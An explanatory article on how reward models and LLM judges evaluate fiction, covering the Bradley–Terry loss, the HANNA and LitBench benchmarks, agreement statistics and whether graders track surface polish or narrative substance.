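# How reward models and LLM judges score stories: fluency, genre convention and narrative substance

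## Reward models, LLM judges and what they are asked to score in a story

Automatic story evaluation is the use of software to judge the quality of fiction. The software is now usually a language model, the same kind of program that writes the stories. Some graders are reward models, which developers train on records of which texts people preferred. Others are LLM judges, general-purpose large language models (LLMs) that are prompted to score a story against given criteria without being trained for the task. Developers use the results to compare models and to train new ones, so a grader's mistakes can affect the fiction that later models write.

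In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) asked an LLM to rate a story from 1 to 5 for empathy, meaning how well the reader understands the character's emotions, and to explain the rating. The story, which opens at a carnival, answers a prompt about a mirror that shows people beside their future soulmate and a narrator who sees nobody else in it. The model gave it a 2, with the explanation that the character's indifference to the mirror was relatable but that no one in the story inspired a strong emotional connection.

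A reader could plausibly give a story a 2, but a model could produce the same score from the first paragraph alone or from a general habit of giving 2s. Any such score may reflect narrative substance (causation, character change, sustained tone, pacing and meaning), which emerges only from following the story, or it may reflect surface features such as grammar, smooth sentences, ornate vocabulary, length and the stock signals of a genre.

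### How a grader arrives at a verdict

A scalar reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and uses it to predict the next word. In *LitBench*, a benchmark of stories from a Reddit writing forum, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) added one linear layer that turns the last hidden state into a single score. They then trained all the model's weights on preference pairs, which are pairs of stories for the same prompt in which one had more upvotes. The model scores each story separately. The training data indicate only which story should score higher, without giving a target score for either.

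The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, converts the two scores into a probability. If story A has score $r_A$ and story B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With scores of 2.0 and 1.0 the difference is 1, and the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Training minimises the loss

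$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If people preferred A, the loss on this pair is about 0.31. If they preferred B, it is about 1.31, and training adjusts the weights more. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, and a raw score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. The loss also does not depend on why people preferred a story. Giving higher scores for any property that tends to accompany the preferred story will lower the loss, whether that property is a well-prepared ending or a larger vocabulary.

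A generative reward model gives its verdict as text. Fein and colleagues trained one version to output a single letter, A or B, after processing both stories, and another to write out its reasoning first, using rationales from GPT-4.1 as training examples. They shuffled the order of the stories because models can favour one position regardless of content. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) criticises earlier story graders for giving a score or a choice without explaining why one story is better. Written reasoning gives people an explanation to inspect, but it is also text generated by the model and does not necessarily describe what produced the verdict.

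An LLM judge has not been trained for the task, so what it scores depends on the prompt. One template in *LitBench* lists imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight, while another has the judge pick the story that would get more upvotes on Reddit. A judge could reasonably choose a different story under each template. A fuller prompt includes a rubric that describes what each score means. In the rubric that Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel used for surprise, a story scores 1 if its ending was obvious from the start or makes no sense, and 5 if its ending is surprising even though the story gave enough clues to predict it.

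Single words in the prompt can matter too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) shows a model two stories, ends the prompt just before the winner's letter, and measures the probability the model assigns to each letter. It first checks whether the judge prefers a story to a ruined copy of it. In a pilot, this check worked with the word "better" in the prompt but failed with "creative".

### What the graders are supposed to notice

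Yang and Jin's (2024) survey, *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?*, defines fluency as a property of individual sentences: correct grammar, no typos, no repetition and ordinary usage. Fluency is easy to score because anyone can check most of these one sentence at a time, in any order. The dimensions that readers of fiction talk about can't be checked this way, and they need definitions precise enough that an experiment could show when a grader misses them.

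Character development is a change in what a character wants, believes or does, together with the events that account for it. Yang and Jin use a looser definition, in which characters are believable and relatable and contribute to the narrative or theme. A reader can write down a character's aims after the first and last scenes and identify the scene that changed them. If an experimenter deletes that scene, the change is left unexplained, and a grader that tracks character development should lower its score.

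Yang and Jin ask whether a story's tone stays consistent throughout. Consistency must allow for changes in mood, since a comic story may turn dark if something in it causes the change. To test for consistency, readers can label the mood of each passage and then look for shifts that no event in the story explains. Testers can create such a shift deliberately by replacing one passage with an equally polished one in the wrong register.

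Pacing is not listed separately among the twelve main criteria in Yang and Jin's table, and the most useful definition comes from narratology, the study of narrative structure. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, explain narratology's distinction between *fabula*, the events in chronological order, and *discourse*, the way a text presents them. Pacing is the relation between the two, meaning how much text each event gets, which can be counted in words, and where the turning points fall. Stretching a journey to three pages and cutting the confrontation at its end to one line ruins the pacing but leaves every sentence as fluent as before.

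Narrative substance isn't visible in a single sentence. "She put the key back in the drawer" might complete a character's development or just describe a minor action, depending on what she did with the key two thousand words earlier.

Polish and substance tend to occur together, which makes it hard for researchers to tell which one a grader is scoring. A writer who can build a plot can usually punctuate, so a grader that responded only to polish would still agree with readers much of the time. This confound is a good reason to measure individual narrative attributes separately, as Liu and colleagues recommend, instead of giving one score for quality.

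### The metrics that came before

Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure only how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference text written by a human. BLEU, designed for machine translation in 2002, counts the short word sequences that the two texts share. ROUGE does something similar and became standard for summaries. Comparing wording makes sense when good answers resemble each other, as two good translations of a sentence often do, but two good stories for the same prompt may have hardly a phrase in common.

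*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced HANNA, a dataset that shows how overlap metrics such as BLEU fail on stories. One prompt imagines an afterlife in which an exterminator must fight every animal he killed. BLEU gives the human story a perfect score because that story is itself the reference. Two machine-written stories both get 0.01, although three human raters scored the first 1, 2 and 3 for engagement and the second 3, 2 and 4. Fein and colleagues note that the creators of the prompt collection behind HANNA had already called such metrics "not useful" for open-ended generation in 2018. Overlap metrics do badly on literary material even when a reference answer exists. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) cites a study of questions about literary works in which these metrics correlated weakly with human judgement, while LLM judges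 given the reference answers came close to human rankings.

Later metrics compared numerical representations of meaning instead of exact words, which accounts for synonyms but still measures closeness to one particular story. Other metrics used no reference story and instead scored text by perplexity, which is lower, and counted as better, when a language model assigns a higher probability to each next word. This is an odd standard for fiction because it gives the best scores to the most predictable story.

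### Measuring agreement

A metric fails when it disagrees with people, and there are several ways to measure that disagreement. The simplest is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the grader picks the text that people preferred. Random guessing gives 50% on pairs and 25% in a test with one preferred story and three rejected ones.

Rank correlation compares whole orderings. Kendall's tau is the number of story pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four stories make six pairs, so if a grader's ranking differs from a reader's in one pair, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. Correlation also avoids a problem with simple score differences, where a grader who gives every story a middling 3 is never far from any reader's scores.

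The correlation between a grader's scores and readers' scores depends on whether it is calculated over systems or individual stories. System-level correlation averages each model's scores over many stories and then compares the grader's ranking of the models with the readers' ranking. Story-level correlation compares the scores of individual stories. Averaging cancels errors, so a grader can rank models well and still score individual stories unreliably. In 2024 Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel reported this pattern for the LLM judges of the time, with very high system-level correlations and moderate to weak story-level ones.

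Whether system-level agreement or agreement on individual stories matters more depends on the use. A leaderboard ranks models by their average scores, so system-level agreement may be enough, provided that the grader's errors cancel out rather than all favour one model's style. Selecting the best of several drafts is more demanding, because a single misjudgement can change which draft is chosen, and the draft with the top score is disproportionately likely to be one that the grader overrates. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection in *StoryAlign*. They had a model write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, had people rank all 16, and compared the drafts that different reward models chose.

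Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use of a grader. The model in training, called the policy, repeatedly writes stories, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards whatever scored well. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues therefore treat story-level correlation as the test of whether a grader is fit to use as a reward. Even that test may be too lenient, since training moves the policy towards texts unlike those used to measure the correlation.

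An agreement figure means little unless we know how well people agree with each other. Raw percentages overstate that agreement because some answers match by chance. In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), a study of tension in stories, human annotators gave matching yes-or-no answers 70.5% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.395 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. HANNA's raters did little better. Their intraclass correlation, which estimates how reliable the average of the three ratings is, was 0.28 for surprise and 0.29 for coherence, and the highest was 0.56 for complexity.

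If readers barely agree about an ending, a judge cannot agree strongly with all of them. *Spoiler Alert* rightly concludes that a low kappa for the judge points to a weak judge only where the human kappa is high. The judge in that study scored 0.257 on average against individual annotators, about 0.13 below the human figure, but came within about 0.03 of that figure when compared with the majority verdict. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) explains that a majority or an average smooths out individual quirks, so a judge can match the consensus on genre, tone and style slightly better than single readers match one another. That result does not show that the judge is a better reader than they are, because a fair comparison would also test each person against the consensus of the others.

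Agreement between graders does not show that their scores are right, because graders with a common bias will also agree. *HoWToBench (2026)* found that LLM judges correlated strongly with one another, but two of them, from the GLM and GPT families, correlated very poorly with human experts.

### Why a grader and a reader might disagree

When a grader and readers prefer different stories, the obvious suspicion is that the grader is responding to surface features, such as smoother prose, greater length or a more recognisably "literary" style. Xia and colleagues report results that fit this suspicion. GPT-4o picked the preferred story 73.3% of the time where fluency was the deciding dimension, against 66.0% for characterization and 63.7% for creativity. This evidence is suggestive at best, because stories were assigned to dimensions using scores from other LLMs, which may apply a different standard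 of fluency. A more direct method is to vary one surface feature while holding others fixed. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* measures how far a judge's choice shifts towards a story as its wording becomes more predictable, at a fixed length.

The fault may instead lie in the human labels. Upvotes on Reddit depend on when a story appeared and who happened to be online, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that social motives also affect them. If one label in five is wrong at random, a perfect grader scores 80%, and a grader that is right 90% of the time scores 74%. Random errors move accuracy towards 50% but not below it, and they do not favour any particular kind of text. Random noise therefore cannot fully explain a grader that reliably scores below 50%, or one whose disagreements with readers all favour the same sort of text. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language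 Models* (2026), for example, an LLM judge strongly preferred machine-written stories, while human evaluators mostly could not tell them from human-written ones. Careful labelling also reduces the noise. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators agreed on its direction and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale.

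The readers whose preferences shaped the grader may also like different things from the readers testing it, in which case nobody has made a mistake. Yang and Jin name character development, interestingness, empathy and surprise as the criteria most open to personal preference, and these are a large part of why people read fiction. Fein and colleagues say that their labels reflect the consensus of Reddit's users, who skew male, educated and middle-aged.

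Taste and noise look the same in a table of percentages, but an experimenter can tell them apart by asking the same readers again a month later. Readers with settled tastes will mostly repeat their choices, unlike readers who were guessing. Surface bias is harder to separate from taste because some readers do like ornate prose. A useful test is to damage the story's substance, leave the prose alone, and check whether the grader's score falls when the readers' scores do.

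## Studies that compare scores story by story

The simplest way to test a grader is to have people and the grader rate the same unaltered stories on the same named dimensions, then calculate how closely their scores agree. Reported agreement ranges from none to 0.87. Judges have improved since the earliest of these studies, but much of the range comes from what the researchers asked, how they calculated agreement, and how much the stories differed in quality.

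### HANNA and the first LLM judges

For HANNA, Chhun and colleagues took 96 prompts and collected eleven stories for each, one by a person and ten by different story-writing systems, which makes 1,056 stories. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria:

- relevance, how well the story matches its prompt;
- coherence, how much it makes sense;
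- empathy, how well the reader understood the character's emotions;
- surprise, how surprising the ending was;
- engagement, how much the reader engaged with the story;
- complexity, how elaborate the story is.

Story-generation researchers already used relevance and coherence more than any other criteria, but had not agreed on a standard set. The other four criteria came from social-science research on what people value in stories.

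The workers saw the human story next to the one they were rating so they could calibrate their scores. They also had to name the first character mentioned, and the researchers threw out any rating made in under 30 seconds. The researchers set the pay assuming that each job would take 90 to 120 seconds, enough time for an ordinary reader to read perhaps 400 or 500 words. Some of these ratings must be first impressions, so a grader whose scores match them may only be matching the judgments of people who skimmed the stories.

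The human stories averaged 3.76 across the six criteria. The best machine system, a version of GPT-2, averaged 2.73, and the weakest averaged 1.86. Chhun and colleagues removed the human stories as outliers before calculating any correlations. This was sensible, because almost any metric can separate a competent story from a broken one. They then tested 72 automatic metrics. Most had a Kendall correlation with readers' scores below 0.5 on individual stories, and many were below 0.3. Most correlations were between 0.4 and 0.7 for the ranking of systems.

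Two years later Chhun and colleagues ran the same test on LLM judges. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, and three open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Beluga-13B, a variant of Meta's Llama 2, did best. Its average Kendall correlation with readers over individual stories was 0.25, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the other three judges and at most 0.18 for the older metrics. If we ignore ties, a correlation of 0.25 means the judge and the readers put about 62% of story pairs in the same order, where guessing would give 50%.

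In ranking systems, Beluga-13B reached 0.70. Individual human raters averaged 0.73 against the human average, a slightly inflated figure because that average includes each rater's own scores. GPT-3.5-turbo ranged from 0.07 to 0.73 depending on the criterion. The ranking covered only about ten systems, and tests of whether Beluga-13B ranked them better than the older metrics did were inconclusive.

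These models were small even by 2024 standards, and their absolute scores are now out of date. The gap between 0.25 and 0.70 is more likely to hold for newer models, because it comes more from the arithmetic than from the particular model.

### How poor scores can produce a good ranking

Suppose three systems write three stories each, and readers and a grader score all nine out of ten. The numbers here are invented.

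| System | Readers' scores | Readers' mean | Grader's scores | Grader's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 7 | 4 | 2, 3, 1 | 2 |
| B | 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 6, 4, 5 | 5 |
| C | 3, 6, 9 | 6 | 8, 7, 9 | 8 |

The readers' and the grader's mean scores both rank C first, B second and A last, so the system-level correlation is 1. Nine stories make 36 pairs, and the grader orders 22 of them as the readers do and 14 the other way round, so the story-level correlation is (22 − 14)/36, or 0.22. The grader gives its lowest score to the story from A that readers scored 7, and among the stories from B it gives its highest score to the one readers liked least.

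With real data, the main cause is that errors cancel when scores are averaged. If a grader's score for a single story is typically off by one point, and the errors are independent, the grader's average over HANNA's 96 stories per system is off by about $1/\sqrt{96}$, or 0.1. The best and worst machine systems in HANNA were almost 0.9 apart, so errors of about 0.1 would rarely change their order.

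The example also shows a weakness in the story-level number. When two stories come from the same system, the grader agrees with the readers on 4 of 9 pairs, which is no better than chance. Its 0.22 comes from the other 27 pairs, where it agrees with the readers 18 times by always preferring C to B and B to A. If each system had a recognisable level of polish, the grader could do this from the first paragraph of each story alone.

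The same effect could influence HANNA's correlations. The 2022 calculation compares stories that different systems wrote for the same prompt, and the 2024 one pools every story from every system. Neither separately measures how well the scores rank several drafts by one model, which is what a developer needs when selecting the best draft or training on the scores. Beluga-13B's correlation could be lower than 0.25 on that task.

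### Tests with expert readers

Online workers who skim stories for 28 cents each set a weak standard, so other researchers have turned to people who read fiction professionally. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which adapts a classic psychological test of creativity. Each story passes or fails a series of separate tests. According to *Literary Language Mashup* (Aleman Manzanarez, Monroy and colleagues, 2026), the tests cover narrative pacing, the balance between scene and summary, the ending, character development, and originality of theme and form, among other things. These criteria are much closer to an editor's vocabulary than HANNA's six.

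The experts applied the test to 48 short stories, 12 of them by professional writers, and the machine-written stories passed fewer tests. Chhun and colleagues summarise the LLM judges' results as showing no positive correlations with the experts. Agreement should have been easier to reach because the set mixed professional fiction with machine output from 2023, which differ greatly in quality. But the judges were also 2023 models, so the result cannot be applied to current ones without a new test.

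*Literary Language Mashup* is a newer attempt that uses much shorter texts. Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues used GrAImes, a set of fifteen questions modeled on how publishers assess submissions. The questions cover literary quality and complexity, then technique, then commercial prospects. Five literature professors had already answered them for six human-written microfictions in Spanish, and sixteen members of a YouTube channel for literature enthusiasts had done so for six machine-written ones. The researchers compared five LLMs with the professors and sixteen LLMs with the enthusiasts, using a prompt written for each role.

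Aleman Manzanarez and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally require at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The LLMs scored below 0.66, and the researchers concluded that LLMs cannot replace human judges of microfiction or short stories, though they can offer a first opinion on editorial quality. Each group had only six texts, so one unusual story can change the result a lot. The professors also read only human writing and the enthusiasts only machine writing, so a difference between the two comparisons could come from the readers or from the texts.

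Harel-Canada and colleagues' Psychological Depth Scale (2024) gave a more favourable result. The scale measures how strongly a story affects its reader, with empathy as one of its dimensions. Agreement among human raters was 0.72, and the reported correlation between LLMs and people averaged 0.51, with a peak of 0.68 for empathy. The average is the safer figure, because the peak is the best of several combinations of model and dimension and is therefore partly due to luck.

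A judge's agreement with people is limited if it scores the same story differently each time. Studies disagree on how consistent LLM judges are. Chhun and colleagues had each judge rate every story three times, and Beluga-13B's intraclass correlation ranged from 0.80 for surprise to 0.93 for coherence, far above the human raters' 0.28 to 0.56. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, found only 40% consistency when the same judge evaluated the same text three times. The results probably differ partly because intraclass correlation treats a 3 and a 4 as nearly the same answer, while a count of matching verdicts treats them as different. Beluga-13B also shows that a judge can be consistent and still be wrong.

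### Two studies with high agreement

Some recent studies report agreement close to the human level. The judge in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* agreed with human annotators 89.9% of the time on a sample of 100 stories, while the annotators agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. The judge labeled stories for a training reward by answering seven questions, none of which asked how good the story was. Four were yes-or-no checks of whether the story followed its prompt, contained remarks to the user such as "Here is your story", was complete and was coherent. The other three asked for a genre, a tone and a style from short fixed lists.

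Chance matches inflate these percentages most when nearly every story deserves the same answer. If 95 stories in 100 are complete, a judge that always answers "complete" agrees with a perfect reader 95% of the time. On the completeness check, the human annotators agreed with each other about every story, and the judge matched them on 94.1%. For coherence, the annotators agreed with each other 97.0% of the time, and the judge matched them 92.7% of the time. These are good results for a filter that removes broken output, but they do not show whether the judge can rank the stories that pass.

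Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation*, wanted an LLM judge for children's stories that illustrate Persian proverbs. Three graduate students rated the quality of 80 stories from 1 to 5, half written by humans and half by GPT-4.1. The researchers compared eight LLMs' ratings with the students' and chose Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The figures below are intraclass correlations.

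| Criterion | Three people with one another | Gemini with the people's mean | Gemini counted as a fourth rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness to the proverb | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Creativity | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Fluency | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Suitability for children | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Overall | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Habibzadeh and colleagues base their case for the judge on the last column, and it is the wrong column to use. It measures the reliability of the average of four raters, three of whom are people who already agree. If the raters spread their scores equally widely, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

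$$R = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation between two raters. For the overall score, the three people's 0.82 implies an $\bar{r}$ of about 0.60. Now add a fourth rater whose scores are pure noise. Three of the six pairs still correlate at 0.60 and the other three at 0, so $\bar{r}$ drops to 0.30 and $R$ comes out at 1.2/1.9, or 0.63. A useless judge would therefore appear to agree quite well.

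Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, was very nearly that judge among the eight candidates. Its agreement with the people's mean overall score was −0.05, but it got 0.64 when counted as a fourth rater.

The middle column is the fair one, and Gemini's 0.74 for relatedness and 0.72 overall are still respectable. Intraclass and Kendall correlations are on different scales, so the gap between these figures and Beluga-13B's 0.25 doesn't measure progress, though some of it probably reflects progress.

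The task was also easier than judging fiction in general, because the human stories in the collection average only 369 words and each has a written moral. In one, travellers throw sticks and stones at a generous walnut tree to knock down its nuts, until its branches break. The proverb is about kindness repaid with harm, and the tree recites it near the end. A judge that can interpret the proverb can match the story to its moral from that speech alone. Creativity can't be checked against a written moral, and on that criterion Gemini's agreement was 0.55, well below the 0.83 between the three people. GPT-4o's was 0.69, which is a reason to choose a judge by its agreement on the dimension that matters, not by its average.

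A follow-up tested the judge on pairs of similar stories. Annotators compared 40 first drafts by a larger Gemma model with the model's own revisions, and preferred the revision 65% of the time. Habibzadeh and colleagues then checked whether the change in Gemini's scores predicted those preferences. The strongest correlation, for creativity, was 0.24 and not statistically significant. Forty pairs are too few to show that the judge can't choose between drafts, but the result gives no reason to trust it to do so.

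### Character, tone and pacing as separate scores

Neither HANNA nor the proverb study has a criterion for character development, tone or pacing. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring narrative attributes separately, but studies of this kind rarely do, so for most of these dimensions the available figures are for a related quality.

Empathy is the criterion closest to character. Chhun and colleagues report system-level correlations between Beluga-13B and readers of 0.73 on empathy and 0.72 on complexity when the prompt asked only for a rating. These figures concern the ranking of systems, not of individual stories. The empathy score also depends on whether the reader understood what a character felt. A single well-described moment can achieve this, so a character who feels the same way from beginning to end could score 5.

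Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026, *CLIN*) give one of the more detailed recent breakdowns by dimension. They had five people and seven LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate 200 short literary texts in Persian on a three-point scale. Half the texts were written by humans and half by GPT-3.5-turbo. The rank correlations between LLM and human ratings, averaged over the seven LLMs, were as follows:

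| Dimension | Human-written texts | Machine-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Creativity overall | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Judges did worst on emotion and attractiveness, and for emotion most of the individual correlations were not statistically significant. Showing the judges scored examples, pooling their votes or having them debate did not consistently improve the results. This suggests that judges may struggle to tell whether a story moves people, but many of the texts are a single sentence with no plot, such as one about a willow that thought it would not tremble in the wind. A judge that fails on these might do better or worse on a whole story that shows why somebody is grieving.

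*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* compares a judge's tone labels with people's. The judge labelled each story humorous, sombre or neutral and matched the human label 81.7% of the time, while people matched one another 84.6% of the time. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 33%, and correcting for it would give about 0.73 for the judge and 0.77 for people. This is a strong result for recognising a story's overall tone, but the labels don't measure whether the tone holds from one scene to the next, since a story that shifts from farce to tragedy for no reason would still get only one.

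The evidence is weakest on pacing. The Torrance Test of Creative Writing has experts assess pacing directly, along with character development, but the null result quoted above covers the whole test and does not show how the judges did on pacing. Lu and colleagues had their judge score film synopses from 1 to 5 on setup, logic, development and originality. Some of the synopses were written by people and others by machines, and earlier research had found worse pacing in the machine-written ones. However, the scores could be compared only with a single label, which counted every human-written synopsis as creative and every machine-written one as uncreative, so agreement on development cannot be calculated.

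### Agreement for other reasons

A correlation shows that two sets of scores rise and fall together, but not what the grader responded to. Chhun and colleagues suspected that their judges were scoring formal quality, meaning vocabulary, syntax and grammar, whichever criterion they were asked to score. Readers' scores on different criteria also move together. In HANNA, coherence and engagement had a Kendall correlation of 0.62, so the scores of a judge that noticed only whether sentences made sense would still correlate somewhat with readers' engagement scores. Chhun and colleagues add that the human raters may also have relied on quick intuition and favoured formally better stories. That seems likely, given that they had two minutes per story.

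The evidence for this is indirect. When asked to explain its ratings under a detailed rubric, Beluga-13B gave no explanation 40% of the time. Workers who checked a sample of 100 of its explanations found that 31% made claims without pointing to anything in the story. The rubric also lowered the correlation between the judges' scores and readers' scores, which is odd if the judges were applying it. However, the explanations used different vocabulary for different criteria, and a judge can have decent reasons for a score but explain them badly.

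Crude word counts are stronger evidence that a metric can correlate with human ratings without any understanding of the story. Chhun and colleagues tested 72 metrics on individual stories. The best predictor of coherence was a count of repeated three-word sequences, with a Pearson correlation of 0.38 in absolute value, and the best predictor of surprise was a count of novel words, with 0.33. Modarres and colleagues replaced their LLM judges with simple formulas, one of which measures elaboration by the variety of the vocabulary. The formulas agreed with people's ratings about as well as the best LLM judge did, or better. We therefore can't assume that an LLM judge has understood a story because its scores reach the same correlation as a word count.

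The range of quality in the sample matters just as much. Suppose readers' scores reflect a story's quality exactly, and the grader's score is that quality plus an independent error. If quality has a standard deviation of $s$ and the error a standard deviation of $e$, the correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

If a grader's error is 1 point and the spread in the stories' quality is 2 points, the correlation is 0.89. If the spread is only half a point, the same grader's correlation falls to 0.45, even though its error is still 1 point.

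HANNA's stories varied a great deal. One machine-written story contains the sentence "hell was a young man, and he was lying on his floor", and a grader gets credit for marking that down. When Chhun and colleagues removed the weakest systems a few at a time, the metrics' system-level correlations worsened markedly on most criteria, then recovered once only a handful of closely matched systems remained. That recovery may not mean much, because so few systems were left to rank. Drafts of one story by a single current model probably differ far less than HANNA's stories did, so a developer who chooses a grader for its published correlation should expect a lower one on those drafts.

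## Tests on pairs of stories that people have ranked

Preference pairs test whether a grader can pick the better of two texts written for the same prompt, as it must when choosing between drafts or rewarding one over the other in training. Results from two large benchmarks of such pairs look incompatible. The best LLM judge on LitBench agreed with readers 73% of the time, but the fourteen judges on WritingPreferenceBench averaged 53.9%, barely better than guessing. Scalar reward models trained on similar pairs reached 78% on LitBench, while those tested on WritingPreferenceBench without such training averaged 52.7%.

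### LitBench and its Reddit votes

The stories in LitBench come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users reply to each other's prompts with stories and readers upvote the ones they like. Fein and colleagues drew 2,480 test pairs from stories posted since January 2023 and 43,827 training pairs from older stories. The test stories average 550 words.

Each story needed at least ten upvotes, at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Within a pair, the winner had to lead by at least a quarter of its own votes. It also had to be the story posted later, so its lead could not be due to having had more time to collect votes. Finally, Fein and colleagues removed pairs until the winner was the shorter story as often as the longer one.

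The timing rule seems to matter a lot. Small reward models trained without it levelled off at 65% on the test set, even though dropping the rule gave them far more training pairs.

One prompt asks for a story with a twist in 50 words or fewer. In the winner, a singer pulls back velvet curtains, performs to thunderous applause, and pours out the shampoo. In the loser, Satan defeats God and smears his blood on the white walls of an asylum. Both stories are fluent and save the twist for the last line, so a grader has to notice something else to pick the winner. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a surprise, a joke or some wordplay, while losers felt dry or confusing. Grammatical errors did not generally distinguish losers from winners.

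| Grader | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model trained on LitBench (Llama, 8B) | 78% |
| Generative reward model, verdict only | just under 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge | 73.1% |
| Generative reward model with written reasoning | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, judge | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1, judge | 70.2% |
| o4-mini, judge | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, judge | 70.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, judge | 65.7% |
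| Qwen 2.5 7B, judge | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge | 58.1% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may score higher. Fein and colleagues tested the judges fairly, showing them every pair in both orders and using 500 training pairs to choose the best of six prompts for each family of models. Three of those prompts asked the judge to predict Reddit's votes.

With 2,480 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 1.8 points. The reward models' five-point lead over Claude is therefore too large to put down to chance, but the order of the judges scoring around 70% could be chance. The true margin is somewhat wider, because the pairs contain only 3,543 different stories and, as *EnGRICH* (2026) notes, the released file repeats some comparisons.

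The reward models' lead over the judges is harder to interpret, because the reward models were trained on tens of thousands of this forum's verdicts, while the judges had to infer its taste from a prompt. The generative model that outputs only a verdict did about as well with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters as at larger sizes. Models that small process complicated text poorly, so much of what can be learned from these votes may not require following a plot.

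Fein and colleagues also tried to find out which features of a story win votes. They reduced each pair to 32 numerical features, had a language model describe the features in words, and trained a simple linear model to predict the winner from them. It picked the winner in 61.2% of pairs it had not been trained on, slightly better than the two weakest LLM judges did on the test set. The feature with the largest weight was sustained first-person narration, which counted against a story, as did long passages of world-building. Witty dialogue and the protagonist's inner thoughts counted in a story's favour. One feature, an abrupt swing from despair to hope, is close to a measure of tonal consistency. It lowered a story's chances, but its weight was small and it was active in only about 5% of pairs.

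### What an upvote measures

An upvote means that somebody liked a story enough to click. Fein and colleagues list timing, social motives, humour and the author's existing reputation among the things that can affect the count. A grader can't learn the author's reputation from the text, so its effect on upvotes adds noise to the labels.

Small vote counts also make some rankings unreliable. Under the benchmark's rules, a story with 14 upvotes can beat one with 10. If votes arrive independently, the typical random error in the difference between those counts is $\sqrt{14 + 10}$, or about 4.9, which is larger than the gap of 4, so a second vote could easily reverse the result. Many losing stories are near the ten-vote minimum, though their opponents may have far more than 14.

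Pooling votes also hides disagreement, so a pooled label can be a poor guide to what a particular reader would choose. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who compared chatbots' answers on a public voting site. The researchers fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each person's votes and found that these rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the pooled ranking. A different rating method raised the figure to 0.43, so the lower one probably partly reflects how few votes each person cast. These people were comparing chatbots in general, and readers of fiction may agree more.

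Fein and colleagues don't report how often a single reader, shown a LitBench pair without the votes, picks the winner. The reward models are nearly as good as a person at this task if readers are right 80% of the time, but well behind if readers are right 95% of the time.

Later users of the benchmark don't always describe the source of its labels accurately. *UniCreative* (2026) calls LitBench "expert-annotated" and says it emphasises coherence, structure and literary quality, but the winners were chosen by voters who weren't experts and weren't told what to value.

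### Do the trained models' choices hold up elsewhere?

Fein and colleagues used crowd workers to test whether their reward model also worked on machine-written stories. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts and ranked them with the 8-billion-parameter scalar model. 46 workers in the US and UK compared the top-ranked story with the bottom-ranked one, and 10 to 13 of them judged each pair. The version published at the EACL conference in March 2026 reports that the workers chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

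In the first version, from July 2025, Fein and colleagues reported 57% and 41%. They also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance on this task, a claim missing from the 2026 version. The 2025 figures leave 2% unexplained, and excluding it raises the 57% to 58.2%, which still doesn't match the 2026 version.

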